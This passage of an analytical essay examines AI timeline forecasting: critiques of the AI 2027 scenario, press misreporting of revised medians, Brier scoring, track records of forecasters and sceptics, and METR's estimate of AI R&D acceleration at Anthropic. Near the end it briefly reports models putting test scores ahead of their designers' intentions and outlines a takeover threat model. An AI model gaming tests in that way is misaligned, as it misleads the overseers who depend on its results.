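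Marcus found that AI 2027 tends to change the subject when it reaches a technical difficulty. It gives little explanation of how anyone would build Agent-3. Instead, the reader learns that the president has seen an early version in a briefing and that his advisers think AGI is close. In the story, Agent-2 gets smarter every day because data centres full of its copies produce training data day and night. Marcus objected that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to produce reliable training data about, say, a drone war between India and Pakistan.

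He also thought the story didn't match its research supplements. He praised the timelines supplement as thoughtful, but pointed out that at most it showed superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, not that it would, and that its own forecasters allowed for much later dates. He complained that the story conveys none of this. This is his best point, and the problems with the timeline model support it. It would hold even if every event in the story came true on time, because readers couldn't tell from the prose how well supported each step was.

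His arithmetic is much weaker. He supposed that the darker ending needs eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent. The result is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion, which is a far more confident forecast than anything in *AI 2027*. He concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He called 5% generous but gave no evidence for it. At 50% each, the eight steps give 0.4%, and at 80% they give 17%. The steps also depend on one another, as he implied when he wrote that delaying the first would delay all the rest. And the calculation covers only one ending, in which engineered human-like creatures replace humanity by 2035, so it can't show that AI is safe, or even that it will develop slowly.

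Marcus also complained that the authors described no other scenarios, although he noted in a footnote that he was setting aside a second ending. He sympathised with their aims. He thought people were too passive about AI and wrote that he couldn't promise AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years.

### How a true title can mislead

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives the following odds for the arrival of AGI.

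| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 25% | 77% |
| Later or never | 23% | – |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, and her median is 2029. She can honestly set a story in 2027 and call it "AGI 2027" while thinking there is a 74% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. Someone who sees only the title will probably assume she expects it in 2027.

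The mode also depends on how she divides up the calendar. If she used two-year periods, 2026–27 and 2028–29 would tie as most likely at 26% each, leaving no single period to put in the title. The median doesn't change when she changes the periods, so it is a safer choice for anyone who must give one date. But it doesn't show that, in this example, there is nearly a one in four chance that AGI comes after 2034 or never.

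According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast when *AI 2027* was published was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander put his own median and those of other team members in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The year in the title was therefore close to Kokotajlo's forecast but a poor guide to Lifland's.

Even without a date in the title, a detailed story tends to place events too early. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a writer who gives each stage its typical length will have the project finish in two years. But the chance of finishing that soon is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the median for the whole project is 11 years. Builders and software engineers know this problem well, because a step-by-step plan leaves out delays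 nobody can name in advance.

Readers can overestimate the time between two milestones if they subtract one published median from the other. Lifland's medians were about 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, three years apart, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which widens the gap between the medians.

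### Was it fair to name the most likely year?

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team wrote its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Alexander explained in his launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "would be annoying to change".

The argument resumed in 2026, when a reader of Ord's essay on broad timelines asked why the team hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between its leaders' medians. Picking the most likely year struck him as a bit disingenuous. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors answered that this was fine as long as the year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about the choice. The scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team thought it better to give one person the final say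 than to design a forecast by committee. In hindsight, the co-author thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's.

The reader thought even 2030 would sound like science fiction to people outside the community. If 2027 passed quietly, he expected many of them to decide that the community was always wrong, and to ignore the warning along with the date. He thought prominent forecasters should lean towards caution in public.

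Another participant replied that caution could equally be a reason to warn people that a serious danger may come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of its coming that soon is below 50%.

That is a good reason to write about 2027. A river authority that sees a 20% chance of a flood this week should warn the people who live on the bank, and if it tells them the chance is 20%, they won't say it was wrong if the week stays dry. The same reasoning makes it more important to give the odds, and doesn't justify a title that leaves readers unable to tell a 20% warning from a firm prediction.

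The objector's proposal also has drawbacks. A story set in 2030 would have given readers less sense of how soon Kokotajlo thought the danger might come, and it would have looked just as mistaken if nothing had happened by 2031. In a separate discussion of the title, one commenter argued that the exact year would matter little. If AI had plainly stopped being an ordinary technology by the end of 2027, nobody would fault the team for the title, and if it hadn't, "AI 2029" would have been no better. The commenter is probably right about how people would eventually judge the forecast, but the argument doesn't help readers who have to make plans in the meantime.

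The team used a survey to help choose the name. One author said afterwards that it hadn't been his first choice, and that the team would probably have changed it if someone they trusted had objected before the launch.

### The "delayed" apocalypse

On 22 November 2025 the team added a note near the top of the *AI 2027* website "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". A footnote on the front page had said much the same from the start. But *AI 2027* also described its scenario as a "best guess" and its goal as "predictive accuracy". It called the leap from competent engineer to superhuman AI during 2027 "roughly our median guess". In context this seems to refer to how fast the change would happen once it began, but a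 reader could easily think it refers to the date.

The note came too late for some careful readers and made no difference to some journalists. In June 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo corrected him in a comment on the post, saying the median had moved before publication, when it was too late to rewrite everything. He pointed to the footnote but conceded that it didn't give his own median of 2028.

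At the end of December 2025 the team released its new timelines model, and in January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. The Irish Examiner ran a Guardian article with a headline about a delay, but the article said well below it that the new forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction. It also reported that the estimate for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence.

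The Independent called the forecast a "doom timeline" in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. But the journalist explained that 2027 had been the most likely year, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than that when it published. Readers who got that far had most of the facts they needed to see that the headline comparison was wrong.

The worst account came from the business magazine Inc., whose article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) began by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humans die in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030.

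The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January that described three kinds of mistake in the press coverage. The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident of a milestone in 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model. The same four had also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings.

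To see how much the second mistake matters, suppose a journalist reports the mode from the table of invented odds above one month and the median the next. She writes in her headline that AGI has slipped by two years, although the forecaster hasn't changed her odds.

A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Those are delays of roughly two and a half and three and a half years, so the journalists were right that the team had become less bullish. But the year each considered most likely had moved less. Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

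The team accepted part of the blame. It conceded that it had given too little prominence to its old medians and its new most likely year. It also changed the website's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's after finding that people mistook Lifland's for Kokotajlo's, even though it had labelled them. It was less apologetic about the charge of false confidence, since it had stated its uncertainty several times in the scenario. A member of the team said in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post that they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

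Within months the dates were moving earlier instead. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had brought his median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote in a title that it "Looks Like" the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", but in the text they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Readers who saw only the headlines would have concluded that the same people had predicted doom for 2027, put it off until the 2030s and then changed their minds again.

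### What a better presentation would contain

More disclaimers alone probably wouldn't help. One critic told an author of *AI 2027* that it already had enough of them, but that its charts, citations and long research papers still made guesswork look like established science. The author agreed that the forecasts relied on a lot of guesswork, but thought people who had spent so long on the subject could guess better than most. He also conceded that the team should have made its uncertainty about timelines clearer.

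Caution can put readers off too. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) compared the scenario's account of biological weapons and drones with the November forecast, in which the same people warn of "an extremely bad position" and present charts. He wrote that anybody who really saw a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be out of their mind with fear. The calm, guarded prose made him wonder why researchers struggle to convince people that they mean what they say. He is only one reader, and a calm tone is no evidence against a forecast. But his reaction suggests that people judge a forecast partly by its tone, so forecasters can't rely on caveats to correct the impression a story leaves.

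Displaying the odds prominently would help more. The title could leave out the year, and the first screen could give one named person's probability that AGI arrives by each of three dates. For the invented forecaster above, these would be 26% by the end of 2027, 52% by the end of 2029 and 77% by the end of 2034. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey is a reason to state them as counts, for example that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 in about 26 of every 100 futures she can imagine. A journalist could copy that sentence into an article, and it would be harder to turn into a prophecy than a bare year. It serves the same purpose as Ord's suggested wording about what leading forecasters expect and can't rule out.

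The authors could also mark which parts of the story they would defend and which they had to invent. They could do this without interrupting the plot by adding a coloured margin or a percentage beside each major turn. The site already has a panel of forecasts that changes as the reader scrolls.

A slower story of similar length and quality would do the most to correct the impression that there is only one likely date. The team once planned a companion called "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median, but its next big scenario was *AI 2040*, which describes what the team wants governments to do. Length matters because readers can more easily imagine whatever gets the most detail. Wennerberg noticed that *AI 2040* includes an end-of-the-world party with champagne in its recommended future, but gives only a few short paragraphs to the option of not building superintelligence at all, which he found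 less exciting and safer. If the team rejects that option as unrealistic, readers could better judge that verdict after seeing the option in as much detail as the others.

When forecasters revise their dates, they should show each person's old and new odds for the same milestone side by side. The AI Futures Project did this in its January correction, which gave a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians going back to 2018. If it had put that history at the top of its December announcement, journalists would have had the right comparison when they wrote their headlines.

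A clearer front page might have attracted fewer readers, and the team had good reasons to want many. Lifland told AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. One reader, commenting on *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, took the message the team intended. He wrote that not everything would happen that fast, but that even 10% of it would "redraw the map".

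## What the forecasting record shows

Enough time has passed to check many forecasts about AI. People who expected AI to become capable and profitable quickly have mostly done better than people who expected slow progress. Their forecasts about politics have been less accurate, and it is too early to judge anyone's forecasts of human extinction or utopia.

### How to score a forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best forecasting exercise on human extinction from AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, and that the organisers wanted persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school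 mathematicians. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The superforecasters' forecast of 0.023 scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Someone with no idea who guessed 50% would have scored 0.25.

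Forecasters can't expect to improve this score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the average is lowest when f equals p.

A score of 0.95 looks very bad, but one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events and exactly one happens, the forecast for that event scores 0.95, but the average over all 43 is about 0.02, which is excellent. More questions help only if they are independent. AI results in a mathematics contest, a programming test and a science exam all depend on how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster who misjudges the speed will get all three wrong for the same reason.

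Comparing people who answered the same question is more informative. In February 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky publicly recorded their probabilities that an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, for Brier scores of about 0.85 and 0.71. Yudkowsky's probability was about seven times the superforecasters', although he too thought a gold probably wouldn't happen.

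### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He started with the numbers in his March 2025 essay, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He then looked at the forecasts he had made since August 2025 as a member of LEAP, a panel that also collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He also used a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences.

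| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
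| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics | Researchers' median: about 2054. Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

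Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He also criticized his own five formal forecasts. Three were within his stated ranges, but the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 he hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he had often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread small gains on difficult tests. If scores are doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

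Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. At worst, events took three times as long as the leaders had said, but that made them only a year late, while the researchers were off by about 28 years on the Millennium problem. Altman's forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* that AI would likely produce new insights in 2026 came true in mathematics.

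The comparison has limits. Most of these forecasts are single numbers without the probabilities that a Brier score requires. Todd describes his 2025 essay's numbers as informal and his panel forecasts as rushed. The measures also overlap, and all come from a period of unusually fast progress, when whoever predicted the most progress was likely to look most accurate, whatever their reasons. The only forecast Todd thinks may turn out too high is his own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

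The record is more mixed in a survey completed before 2025's results were known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters whose views resembled those common among AI safety researchers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about the RE-Bench research problems. They overestimated the result on one programming test, forecasting 88% when it was about 81%, and underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when it was 82%.

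The same forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world than on its test scores. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score on these three questions was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show that they had no skill.

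People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to progress towards it. Accurate forecasts of test scores therefore don't show who is right about timelines.

Some forecasters publish their results but not how sure they were of each prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by an investor, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is admirable, but readers can't tell whether the 48% hit rate reflects perfect calibration, from a forecaster who was 48% sure each time, or serious overconfidence, from one who was 90% sure.

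Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Alexander judged in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that they had got the overall pace "just right" by 2023. Researchers who answered a similar survey in mid-2022 did worse, expecting AI to need years to write a decent high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do within months of the survey. When the LEAP panel answered questions again in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

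### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 looks like*, his August 2021 essay, published 15 months before ChatGPT. He worked forward one year at a time to 2026, much as his team later did with *AI 2027*. Clara Collier, who went through the results with him, called his predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The main claims fared as follows.

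| Year | Kokotajlo's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right in substance: ChatGPT came out that November and paid versions followed |
| 2023 | Amid enormous hype, revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | Right: OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | Companies stop training much bigger models, and the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Partly right: the figure was close, but companies did train some bigger models |
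| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024 | AI propaganda surges before Kamala Harris wins an election | Wrong: he says he basically missed on propaganda, and Donald Trump won |
| 2025 | Companies improve models by letting them run longer before they answer | Right |
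| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, and the same methods later produce useful assistants | Wrong: a good Diplomacy AI appeared in 2022, and assistants came from training on mathematics, code and web research |
| 2025 | Researchers set traps to see whether AI will misbehave, and the results are confusing | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious work, but world economic growth doesn't speed up | Right so far |
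| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories, including a Christian one with its own email and social network | Wrong |

Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately took this back and listed some of the mistakes. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is still impressive. He foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then agents. He told Collier that he was "kind of" lucky to get the exact years.

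In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the blogger Cleo Nardo (2026) found that the technical forecasts had held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones hadn't. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that people could forecast AI's abilities by extending straight lines on graphs and believing the result, even when it sounded like science fiction. There is no such line for predicting how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States will negotiate with China.

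The division isn't perfect. Kokotajlo wrongly expected game-playing to lead to useful agents, which was a technical question, and he correctly predicted the dispute over chips, which was a geopolitical one. His forecast about propaganda is also hard to score. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anybody realising, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Readers can't learn much from the forecast if even a lack of visible propaganda is compatible with it.

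Selection is a bigger problem, because readers in 2026 discuss Kokotajlo's essay because it turned out well, and other people at the workshop he wrote it for also wrote about the future. Suppose 50 people write detailed scenarios and each has a 5% chance of being impressively accurate by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Kokotajlo derived his order of events from an argument about what companies would obviously try next, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a forecast that people were watching before the results came in is a fairer test, and *AI 2027* was one of the most closely watched forecasts ever made about AI.

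### How AI 2027 did in its first year

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in its own AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027*'s least accurate prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than the scenario assumed. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as the team's model predicted, but about two-thirds as fast as shown on a faulty graph the team had published.

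The AI Futures Project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on track, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people would use them for everyday errands. It admitted that some predictions were easy because they were already true when it wrote them. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the best American companies were within about two months of each other. The size of the lead matters in the scenario because a company with a small lead has less time to stop and check whether its AI is safe.

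The forecasters graded *AI 2027* themselves, and self-graders can be generous, but they used the harsher of two averages. Averaging by category put progress at 65% of the forecast pace. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given 75%, because seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. At 65%, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, a figure Todd cites in calling *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he compared.

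### Eight years of changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back as far as it could trace them. The rows for 2026 after January come from the team's later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
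| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First half of 2022 (Lifland: July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
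| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across the team | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across the team |

The oldest entries are rough. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo gave only a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the team worked out a median from that. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself.

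Lifland's median forecast moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting a revision to 2035 in mid-2024. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly. His later revisions went in both directions.

The team did change its mind, as critics who mocked the delays of 2025 said, but the changes were small compared with the range of more than 20 years that Ord found in Kokotajlo's forecast. A fairer complaint would be that somebody who revises a forecast every few months will always have a recent one that looks good. A proper score would count every version, not just the last one before the event.

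The move back towards earlier dates began in spring. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were impressed by how fast people were taking up coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who had stood by their predictions of automated AI research. The largest move came in November, mostly because of METR.

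### What METR found at Anthropic, and what Anthropic removed

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after spending 11 weeks with the company's data. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

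METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's employees thought AI had sped up their own work by much more. In polls on the company's chat system, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

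Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The cuts limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The cuts also included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but outsiders can't check its reasoning, and METR itself had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

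Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His reason may be a good one, but defenders of explicit forecasts say that other people can check them, and here the evidence that moved those forecasts most is secret.

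The parts METR did publish leave room for doubt. The index covers tasks with results that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. One company may have sped up more than the other, or METR's figure may be too high.

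### A range that was too narrow

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.74. In forecasts the team had published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

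If METR is right, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. Here the best-known forecasters of fast progress were too sure that progress would be slower than it was, although people usually call forecasters overconfident for expecting too much too soon.

This surprise calls for the same caution as any result from a single question, and the outcome is only an estimate. If the overall speed-up were at the bottom of METR's range and AI's share were still 80%, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, and the forecast would look much less bad.

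The team looked for what had gone wrong in its model but reached no firm conclusion. It kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and their median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. The model's forecasts for the next few months are doubtful, because it had given the present such a low probability that the matching simulations were among its most unusual. Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

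Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. But about six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

### Sceptics and early believers

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted that AI would keep becoming more intelligent. In autumn 2026 he and Alexander exchanged open letters, after Pinker had turned down a public debate because he considered such events confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

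Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's earlier doubts, beginning in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022, models couldn't answer how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Three years later an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

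Alexander was right about what AI would be able to do, and Pinker was wrong. Their disagreement about the nature of intelligence is harder to settle. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores, which is evidence against the idea that their skills are largely unrelated. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Someone who designs a drug or a weapon, unlike a mathematician proving a theorem, has to test whether it works.

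Other sceptics also made confident forecasts. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and disappointed many users, White House officials declared that the idea of imminent AGI had been proved wrong. They gave no date or odds, so their claim can't be scored. They were right if "imminent" meant within a year or so, because AGI still hadn't arrived by December 2026, but one disappointing product couldn't rule out AGI within several years. Suppose such a release is 30% likely if AGI is five years away and 60% likely if it is much further off. Someone who thought the two timelines equally likely should then lower the chance of the shorter one from 50% to 33%.

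Rationalists made worse mistakes in their early years. In a post on deference, Garfinkel recalls that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Before that, Yudkowsky had argued that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. He was in his late teens and early twenties, and later disowned much of what he wrote then. Still, a sceptic who dismissed those dates would have been right, and anyone who counts the community's successes since 2021 should count these failures as well.

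Some more recent forecasts of AGI have also been too early. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and several other people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He thinks they are far outnumbered by people who dismissed AGI as science fiction for years and now say it might come in the 2030s.

### Capabilities and catastrophes

These successes are almost all about what AI can do and how much people will pay for it. A forecast that AI will take over the world depends on at least two more claims, that AI will have goals its makers didn't intend and that people will fail to stop it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of superhuman AI by 2035 and a 10% chance that it would then take over, for a total of 3%. If the record leads them to raise the first number to 70%, the total rises to 7%. For a reader who makes the same change but puts the second number at 50%, the total rises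 from 15% to 35%. The record gives neither reader a reason to adopt the other's second number.

There is some early evidence about AI's goals. Mother Jones notes that leading models have tended to put good test scores ahead of what their designers want, most prominently in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nardo credits forecasters with predicting this sort of misbehaviour by reasoning about it. But cheating on a test is far less serious than seizing power, and researchers can still study it and try to correct it.

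Whether people will stop a dangerous AI is mainly a political question, and these forecasters have done worst on politics. Nardo observes that the AI Futures Project takes the political response as given in its models instead of predicting it. Governments that impose a pause, or voters who demand one, could therefore decide the outcome in ways that the forecasters' best methods don't cover.

Predictions of utopia are just as untested. AI has solved famous mathematical problems and made a few companies very large, but it hasn't yet ended poverty or ageing. Accurate forecasts of AI's test scores are no evidence that it will.

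People can also score forecasts of extinction only if humanity survives, so forecasters who gave extinction a low chance will always score better. Those who gave it a high chance would be closer if it happened, but that could never show up in the record. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will have a Brier score of 0.01 and someone who gave it 90% will have 0.81 (lower is better).

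## How to act when the probabilities are disputed

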